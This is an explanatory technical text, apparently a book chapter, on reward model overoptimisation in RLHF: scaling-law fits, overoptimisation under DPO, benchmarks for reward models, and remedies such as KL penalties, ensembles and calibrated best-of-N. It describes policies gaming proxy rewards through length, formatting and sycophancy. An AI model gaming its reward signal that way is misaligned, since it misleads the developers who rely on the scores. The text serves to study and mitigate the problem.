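The average score keeps rising as N increases, but quality peaks at around N = 100 and then collapses. This is called overoptimisation, or reward hacking. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

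### Measuring the curve

Tracing such a curve with human judgements would take a very large number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model to supply the gold score. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as chosen. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

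The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the starting policy's gold score set to zero, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods and between reward models, and $\beta$ isn't the KL coefficient. A larger $\alpha$ means a faster initial gain, and a larger $\beta$ means an earlier decline. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero.

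| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

With invented constants of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score for best-of-N peaks at 1.0 when $d = 2$, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 147 samples. At 16 nats, the score is back to its starting value. For reinforcement learning, with invented constants of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gold score reaches its peak of 1.79 at 20 nats and returns to its starting value at 148 nats.

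Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several, so they describe the data without explaining it. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near zero, where its slope is infinite. The team chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), but it also accurately predicted the gold score up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Larger proxies withstood optimisation better. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was about the same for every proxy size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as size increased. More data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same data barely helped. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, four passes gave 0.684, and a single pass through 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655.

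In a comparison of only two policy sizes, the larger policy didn't exploit the proxy more. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much two methods have optimised. Plotting the gold score against the proxy score instead made the two methods look much more alike, with reinforcement learning reaching a higher peak. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) later calculated the highest average score any method could reach at each KL divergence. Best-of-N came close to that limit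 on two tasks, while PPO, GRPO and DPO stayed well below it even after an extensive search for good settings.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and the curve for a single prompt can look quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 chose "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 chose a response about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

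The gold model therefore scored the pothole higher than the sponge, which shows the experiment's main limitation: it measures only how far a proxy departs from the model that labelled its data. Any mistake in the labels themselves is treated as correct, so the total error could be larger with human labels.

### How far a given amount of data can go

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model qualities as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ nats, they prove that no method can improve average quality by more than

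$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The second term is there because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. In this model the data carry no information about any other response, so the best possible outcome is to find the best of those $2M$. The highest of $n$ normal draws grows only as $\sqrt{2\log n}$.

This implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. I would use this result to judge how fast the budget should grow, not to choose its value, because nobody knows $p$ for a real task, and real reward models do generalise to responses outside their data.

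The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score under best-of-N, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. A curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so for that proxy we can't tell from the data which of the two slowest-growing forms is right, but the returns to more comparisons clearly diminish quickly. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses, but didn't train a policy.

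### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate proxy reward model to exploit, but the quality of its outputs still rises and then falls with further optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three losses and seven KL coefficients. Instead of using a gold score, they had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

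For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, although a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about as well. Many runs with a small KL coefficient peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately.

The largest model showed little or no decline with a loss called IPO. DPO's loss keeps pushing the chosen and rejected responses apart, while IPO's is zero once the gap between their implicit rewards reaches a fixed target:

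$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \big(\hat{r}(x,y_c) - \hat{r}(x,y_r) - 1\big)^2$$

The cause here, unlike in RLHF, is that a preference loss doesn't constrain responses that nobody compared, as in the earlier three-response example. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues showed this with a small artificial task and a single preference pair. Under all three losses, training made both responses in the pair less likely and moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

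In the summarisation runs, the win rate at first improved as the chosen responses became less likely, and it fell only after their probability had dropped a long way. A drop in probability is therefore not a warning sign by itself. The training loss and the implicit reward's accuracy also had little relation to the win rate, so a developer who watches only these figures can't tell when to stop training.

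### One peak in best-of-N

Khalaf and colleagues prove that as N increases in best-of-N, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, so a developer who finds a peak doesn't need to look for a second one. They call their theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", but it allows the true reward to rise steadily, decline from the start, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

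A simple case shows how early the peak can come. Suppose each response's quality equals its percentile by proxy score, from 0 to 1, except that everything above the 95th percentile is worthless. Average quality is then

$$\frac{N}{N+1} \times 0.95^{\,N+1}$$

This is 0.45 for a single response, 0.62 for best-of-4 and 0.39 for best-of-16. With a reward model that is right about 95% of responses, best-of-16 is therefore worse than taking a single response.

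Khalaf and colleagues also tested trained proxies with 44 million parameters. They used 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts and took the gold score from a reward model trained on human preferences. With some proxies, the gold score rose and then fell as optimisation increased. Others matched the gold score so poorly that the best choice was to ignore them.

### What policies exploit

Longer responses are the best-documented result of optimising the score too far. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 responses with a reward model trained on Anthropic's comparisons and found a strong correlation between score and length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that most of the increase in reward during RLHF came from longer responses in the three settings it studied. Training with a reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised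 fine-tuning, which suggests that the evaluations also favoured length.

Length and score are still correlated in recent models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 on RewardBench 2 for an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. Some of this correlation may be justified, since a longer response can contain more useful information.

Part of the length bias comes from annotators, such as Stiennon and colleagues' labellers, who preferred longer summaries. The rest comes from how models generalise. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues identify reward models as the main source of the bias because they are easily influenced by length biases in the preference data. Gao and colleagues suggest that if longer responses are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, even at lengths where annotators would object.

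Weaker models seem to rely more on response length. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues measured how well length alone predicted the implicit reward on new responses. Length predicted the reward best for the smallest policy and for policies that the KL coefficient kept close to the reference model.

Policies can exploit formatting in a similar way. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) groups it with verbosity, politeness and agreement with the user as surface features that correlate with high scores without making a response better. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that policies adopt these features because they are easier to produce than better reasoning. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how much of a preference for lists or headings comes from annotators, who may find them easier to read.

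Sycophancy, or agreement with the user, could come from annotators who share the user's mistake or don't check the facts. But in the Olmo 3 case described earlier, the preference labels mostly favoured correcting the user, and the policy learned to agree instead because of the general contrast between the two models that wrote the response pairs.

The labellers for OpenAI's 2019 summariser, by contrast, themselves preferred copied sentences, so a more accurate reward model would have made the copying worse.

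Developers can correct for a known feature directly, as NVIDIA did with its length adjustments. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve to the relation between length and score, whereas earlier corrections often assumed a straight line, and reports better results with best-of-N and DPO. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) penalises the reward model during training for depending on length, and reports better results than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. But such corrections don't always carry over to new data. The correction in *One Bias After Another* raised the correlation for the Allen Institute model from 0.37 to 0.44.

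### KL penalties and early stopping

The remaining remedies don't require the developer to know which feature the policy will exploit. The most common is the KL penalty. Under the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective, overrating a response by 1 point multiplies its probability relative to other responses by $e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. That is a factor of 2.7 for β = 1 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the damage grows exponentially with the error and with 1/β. The damage must level off, since no response can have a probability above 1, but a small β makes a policy very sensitive to errors.

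A KL penalty may only have the same effect as stopping training early. When Gao and colleagues added one to PPO, the policy had a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but the same gold score. They caution that this result could depend heavily on their settings. Khalaf and colleagues cite a proof that a KL penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme errors are fairly common.

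To stop early at the right point, a developer has to check the policy periodically with a more trusted measure. Two policy sizes peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, which suggests that a developer could find the peak with a small policy first, though two sizes are weak evidence.

### Ensembles and averaged weights

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the results, usually by averaging. If the models' errors have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of $\eta$, the average of $n$ models has an error of

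$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \eta(n-1)}{n}}$$

If the error in each reward model's score has a standard deviation of 1, averaging five models with independent errors reduces it to 0.45. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces it only to 0.77, and no number of models can get it below 0.71.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble of $n$ reward models grows, a policy trained on their average score approaches the policy that their expected score would produce, with a gap that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the models are right on average, the limit is the best policy for the true reward, but if they share an error, the policy learns it. Shared errors are likely because developers often build all the models from the same language model and preference data. The paper doesn't test ensembles, but it cites earlier experiments in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation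 without eliminating it.

Running several reward models also multiplies the compute needed for scoring. Averaging their weights into a single network avoids this, but the models generally have to be fine-tuned from a common starting point, which makes them more likely to share errors. The proof doesn't cover this method because averaging weights isn't the same as averaging scores.

### Training against a set of possible rewards

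Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the true reward has a correlation of $r$ with the proxy on the reference model's responses. Many reward functions satisfy that condition, and the method trains the policy to do well under the worst of them. For a policy that raises the average proxy score by $G$ standard deviations, the guaranteed gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is

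$$rG - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - 1$$

The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy is from the reference model. It rises much more steeply than KL divergence when the policy favours responses that the reference model rarely produces. The table applies the formula to the earlier example of three responses with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores 0, 1 and 2.

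| Policy | Gain in proxy score | Guaranteed true gain, r = 0.9 | Guaranteed true gain, r = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimum for β = 1 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Optimum for β = 0.1 | 1.66 | 1.01 | −0.35 |

The more aggressive policy is the better choice when the proxy is good, but a poor proxy could make it worse than the reference model. The cautious policy is guaranteed to improve on the reference model even when the proxy is poor.

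Liu, Sun and Zheng tested the method on four simulated control problems and one RLHF task, in which a 70-million-parameter model supplied the proxy reward and an 8-billion-parameter model the true reward. Their policies had the best worst-case results and were competitive on the true reward. In the RLHF task, an ensemble improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy. The method optimises the worst-case result, so that comparison favours it. The developer also has to choose $r$ without knowing the true reward, and the guarantee does not cover responses that the reference model never writes.

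### Calibrated sampling

A small set of trusted labels can show how far to rely on the proxy when a model is used. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, takes responses with both proxy and true scores and finds the N at which the slope of the true reward is zero. If $q(u)$ is the average true reward at percentile $u$ of the proxy score, the condition is

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1 + N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0$$

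For N = 16, the weight on $q(u)$ is positive above the 94th percentile and negative below it. Raising N therefore helps only if the top 6% of responses by proxy score are actually better than the ones just below. In the example where everything above the 95th percentile was worthless, the condition gives 4 as the best N. The same approach can set the randomness in soft best-of-N, which reached the peak in experiments without the later decline.

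*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* extends this to several scores at once. Wang and colleagues used four small language models to grade solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. Each grader scored a solution by the average log probability it gave to the solution's tokens. They chose a weight for each grader using 200 problems with known results, then tested on 1,119 others. The table gives average accuracy for 20 to 200 samples per problem.

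| Policy writing the solutions | Single response (%) | Best uncalibrated best-of-N (%) | Calibrated weights (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

Calibration added up to 3.4 points over the best uncalibrated method, but it added nothing for the strongest policy. In a separate test with multiple-choice questions and an artificial proxy, the method could even learn to give the proxy a negative weight, which helped when the proxy was wrong often enough to be informative. These gains depend on trusted labels for the kind of prompt users will send, which are easy to get for mathematics problems with known results but not for requests for advice or essays.

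### Fresh preference data

Every remedy so far limits the use of a flawed score. New comparisons of the policy's latest responses can improve the score where it has become unreliable. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

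$$d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

With the earlier constants of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, one round to the peak gives 1.79, and four rounds over the same distance give 4.28. The team didn't test either assumption, and the formula must fail for large $k$, since it predicts unlimited gains from ever smaller rounds. The direct evidence comes from Anthropic, where crowdworkers preferred a policy trained with refreshed comparisons to one trained on the same amount of data without them.

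Collecting new human comparisons helps with errors that annotators can see. If a reward model has started to favour absurdly long responses, annotators will reject them and the next reward model will learn from that. But if the policy has learned to write false claims that look right, those responses may win the new comparisons too, and another round of training will reinforce them.

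## What test accuracy says about usefulness

The surest way to compare reward models would be to train a policy with each one and have people judge the results, but few developers can afford that. They usually rely on ranking accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which a reward model scores the better response highest. For a test set $D$ of preference pairs, it is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x,y_c) > r(x,y_r)\big]$$

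Suppose a reward model gives the chosen and rejected responses scores of 2.0 and 0.5 in one pair, 0.52 and 0.50 in another, and −1.0 and 4.0 in a third. It scores the chosen response higher in two of the three pairs, so its accuracy is 2 out of 3. Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gap, so the narrow win counts as much as the clear one, and the 5-point miss counts the same as a miss of 0.01 would.

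A developer who concludes that a more accurate reward model will train a better policy is making four unsafe assumptions: that the test's labels reflect what the developer wants, that the test responses resemble the policy's, that every error does about the same harm, and that only the order of the scores matters.

### From RewardBench to RewardBench 2

RewardBench (2024), the first widely used test, has 2,985 prompts with two responses each. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *RM-Bench* that the makers of such tests often save money by taking the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. A reward model can then do well by recognising the strong model's style.

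In RM-Bench, both responses usually come from GPT-4o, and the rejected one contains a mistake that is easy to miss. For example, one response correctly describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and an otherwise identical response replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". An 8-billion-parameter reward model gave the correct response 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong one 4.66.

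Each response also comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The best reward model overall, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model from 2024, was right 89.0% of the time when the correct response had the more elaborate style and 74.7% when the styles matched. Its accuracy fell to 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing, when the wrong response had the more elaborate style. Reward models have since improved, from this model's average of 70.1% across all the comparisons to 82.6% for the Skywork-Reward-V2 model from the earlier comparison with judges.

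*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts in six domains. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one good response and three bad ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time instead of 50%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased messages from real users, so developers are less likely to have trained on them.

| Domain | Prompts | What the good response does | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge (%) |
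| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Meets a checkable condition, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the correct result | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a request that a written standard rules out | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 495 | Addresses the question asked, not a similar one | 98.4 | 80.5 |
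| Ties | 102 | Several responses are correct | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average of domains | 1,865 | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The Skywork model had the highest average in the 2025 paper. That average weights all domains equally, so one Ties prompt counts nearly five times as much as one Focus prompt. Google has since released stronger models than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's result is a poor guide to how well the best judges would do now.

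The Ties prompts have many correct responses, such as the seven colours that satisfy "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of the score depends on whether every correct response scores above every incorrect one. The rest depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect responses is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct ones. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.6 and "brown" 2.4. The order is right, but the 0.4-point gap between "red" and "green" is larger than the 0.2-point gap between "green" and "brown". Training a policy on these scores would reward switching from "green" to "red" more than switching from "brown" to "green". If "brown" scored 1.0, the model would meet both criteria.

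Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Part of that drop comes from having to choose among four responses instead of two. Under the Plackett–Luce model, a reward model that ranks a good response above a bad one 90% of the time would pick the good response over three bad ones only 75% of the time.

### Best-of-16 and PPO give different pictures

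Malik and colleagues checked whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models perform in use. A supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models picked one. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the responses they picked. A strong correlation makes sense because this procedure, called best-of-N, only needs a reward model to order the responses to one prompt, which is what RewardBench 2 measures.

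The high correlation is also partly due to the experiment's set-up. The 113 reward models ranged from very good to very bad, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The policy was also fairly weak. With stronger policies, more of the 16 responses were correct, so the choice of reward model mattered less.

The team then used 17 reward models to train the same Tülu policy with PPO. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. A version trained with DPO on the Tülu preference data averaged 60.3.

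| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Built on a Tülu model, training prompts like the policy's | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but with reversed labels in the training data | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on a Tülu model, different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

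A very low benchmark score was a useful warning. But among the nine reward models in the top row, benchmark scores spanned 19 points while the resulting policies performed almost equally well, and the best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. Training that reward model for three passes through its data instead of one reduced its benchmark score to 49.8 but lowered the policy's score by just half a point. PPO may be able to improve the policy only a limited amount on these prompts, in which case a fairly crude ranking could be enough to get most of the improvement.

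The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were best at choosing among 16 responses, yet one of them improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Lowering the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 didn't close the gap. This is surprising because Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same base model and differ only in post-training.

Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the model they were built on. This might make a policy write more like another model, but nobody has shown that it caused the poor PPO results. Three reward models with one other origin are also weak evidence for a general rule. Even so, the researchers' advice is sensible. They recommend using the data and settings behind a high-scoring reward model to train a new one from a model related to the policy, instead of downloading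 the finished reward model.

Switching to another benchmark wouldn't have revealed the problem. Across these 17 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with four other sets of test scores, all of which put the Llama-based models at or near the top.

### The first checks against human votes

*Preference Proxy Evaluations*, an earlier benchmark, used people to judge the trained policies. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and scored them with nine well-regarded reward models. For each reward model, they built preference pairs by choosing the highest-scoring response to each prompt and rejecting another picked by random rank, then trained a policy on those pairs with DPO. They put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses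 from two anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes.

The policies' ratings ran from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the model before training. The top policy's 38-point lead means it would beat the starting model only about 55% of the time. Four of the nine policies rated slightly below the starting model, but within the margin of error. Among these nine reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with lower policy ratings.

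Accuracy on 16,038 earlier Chatbot Arena votes predicted the results much better, with a correlation of 0.77. Emphasising each reward model's weakest categories raised the correlation to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak, so strength in one area wouldn't offset errors in another.

However, nine outcomes are too few to establish much. A correlation of 0.77 from nine points has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the team chose the best predictor after comparing many measures. The benchmark's votes and the final ratings also came from the same website, so the correlation may partly reflect its users' tastes staying the same.

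The evidence from RM-Bench is weaker still. Liu, Yao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between its scores and the results of PPO-trained policies, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. But they tested only four reward models, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

### Accuracy on the policy's own responses

A benchmark's responses come from a fixed set of models, while reinforcement learning uses the reward model only on what the current policy writes. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how far accuracy on benchmark responses carries over to the policy's responses. They trained five new reward models on pairs labeled with the gold score from ArmoRM, an existing reward model. The share of pairs written by the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, ranged from none to all, and the rest came from UltraFeedback.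 The table shows three of the five, along with ArmoRM itself and a version of ArmoRM with its scores moved closer together but kept in the same order.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses (%) | Variance of scores on the policy's responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs from the policy | 66.0 | 63.0 | 0.630 |
| Half from the policy | 64.0 | 75.8 | 0.555 |
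| None from the policy | 58.7 | 76.2 | 0.314 |
| Gold (ArmoRM) | 100 | 100 | 0.256 |
| Gold, squeezed | 100 | 100 | 0.111 |

A test on UltraFeedback responses would rank the three trained models in the exact reverse of how well they judge this policy's responses. The model that scored highest on that test was only 58.7% accurate on the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues found that such models worked poorly for training policies and tended to cause overoptimisation. To avoid choosing the wrong model, a developer can fairly cheaply test the models on pairs of responses sampled from the policy and labelled by a trusted judge.

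Other kinds of mismatch matter too. RMGAP showed that models with good general accuracy often fail when a prompt asks for a particular style, and the accuracy of implicit rewards can fall sharply when someone rewords the responses.

### Accurate scores that are too close together

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. Suppose a policy writes three responses equally often. One reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, and another scores them 0, 0.01 and 0.02. Both are perfectly accurate. Subtracting the average gives advantages of −1, 0 and 1 for the wide scores and −0.01, 0 and 0.01 for the narrow ones, so the narrow scores produce updates a hundredth of the size. The KL penalty also matters more when the scores are narrow. With β = 0.1, the best policy would write the top response over 99.9% of the time with the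 wide scores, but only 37% of the time with the narrow ones.

If the narrow scores merely used smaller units, a developer could multiply them by 100. The harder case is a reward model that separates responses well in general but gives nearly equal scores to the ones this policy tends to write. Razin and colleagues therefore put all their reward models on a common scale before measuring the variance of the scores on the policy's responses:

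$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

The time needed to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount is provably at least proportional to the inverse cube root of this variance's average over the training prompts. The narrow scores have 10,000 times less variance than the wide ones, so the minimum time is about 22 times as long if everything else is equal. A reward model that ranks nearly every pair wrongly can raise the true reward faster at first than a perfectly accurate one, if it scores one good response far above the rest. That result is for a simplified policy that can set the probability of each response separately.

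The experiments with language models fit the theory. The team trained the Pythia policy with RLOO, which compares each response's score with the average of the others in its group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Training on the squeezed gold score improved the policy much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the trained reward models even raised the gold score faster than training on the gold score itself.

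After one pass, the increase in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. Only a handful of reward models were tested, and the negative correlation is partly due to one whose rewards were deliberately squeezed into a narrow range.

High variance isn't enough without accuracy. In a second experiment with public reward models, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model had the highest variance for every policy. Policies trained on it raised its score the most, but it was too inaccurate for this to produce a higher gold score. The best reward model differed from policy to policy, so no single ranking of reward models is right for every policy. Accuracy matters more the longer training continues. With the less accurate reward models, the gold score levelled off sooner and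 could then fall.

GRPO restores the full size of the update by dividing by the standard deviation of each group's scores. Both sets of scores in the example become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. This helps if the small differences are real, but they are often noise, which GRPO amplifies too. Suppose irrelevant details shift each score by about 0.05 points. That hardly affects the ranking when the scores are 0, 1 and 2, but when they are 0, 0.01 and 0.02, the worst response would score above the best 39% of the time.

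*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error in GRPO's update that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards improved both the quality and the variety of responses when the scores came from a Bradley–Terry reward model. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* similarly reports that, in a diagnostic run with graded rewards, the policy improved faster and reached a higher peak without the division.

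Pass/fail checks, by contrast, give rewards with little noise. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation of such rewards mainly changes how much each prompt counts. A prompt that the policy solves in 1 of 16 attempts gets 23% of the weight of one that it solves in 8 of 16 without the division, and 48% with it.

GRPO therefore fixes the size of the updates but can't recover a difference in quality hidden by noise. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also apply to GRPO, and that multiplying the scores didn't change their results. They suggest sampling more responses to each prompt, or training the reward model to score good and bad responses further apart.

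### More accurate judges that train worse policies

Generative judges give a verdict instead of a score, so their usefulness in training depends on which verdicts they get wrong. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested this with short stories in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on Reddit votes, and it matched 79% of held-out votes. They then used its labels on pairs of stories to train smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one judge with GRPO to reason before its verdict and another with supervised fine-tuning to give its verdict immediately.

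At every size, the reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed test. The team then used the judges to train policies with online DPO and gave each policy an Elo rating based on the gold judge's verdicts. A 100-point Elo lead means winning about 64% of the time. Each policy's peak is its highest rating during training.

| Policy (parameters) | Judge (parameters) | Direct-verdict judge's lead in peak rating | 95% interval |
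| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Policies trained with the less accurate direct-verdict judges peaked higher in seven of the eight settings, and the interval for the difference excludes zero in five. The intervals reflect uncertainty in the recorded comparisons but not variation between repeated training runs.

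Accuracy was also a poor guide to when to stop training a judge. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the same judge did after 50 more training steps, when its accuracy was 82.3%. Judge size was a more reliable guide to policy quality, at least for direct-verdict judges. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the average of the five highest ratings rose from 1467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1630 with a 14-billion-parameter one.

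Policies trained by reasoning judges also fell further from their peaks, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the other policies. In one run, the policy's rating by its own reasoning judge kept rising while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

Raychev and colleagues don't know the cause. They point out that the effect of a wrong verdict on DPO's update depends on the pair, so two judges with equal accuracy can push a policy in different directions. Rare errors can also matter a great deal. The earlier example of a reward model that misjudged one response in 1,000 would have a ranking accuracy of about 99.8%, yet best-of-10,000 returned a bad response almost every time.

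The comparison doesn't show that reasoning itself was harmful, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. In the RRC experiments, letting a judge reason first slightly improved one benchmark result and worsened another. Raychev and colleagues' main experiments also cover only creative writing, where no program can check a verdict.

The gold judge is a more serious limitation. It is a direct-verdict Qwen3 model, so it and the direct-verdict judges may share preferences that people don't have. A high gold rating also didn't guarantee varied writing. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and a direct-verdict judge of the same size, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak began with the same line.

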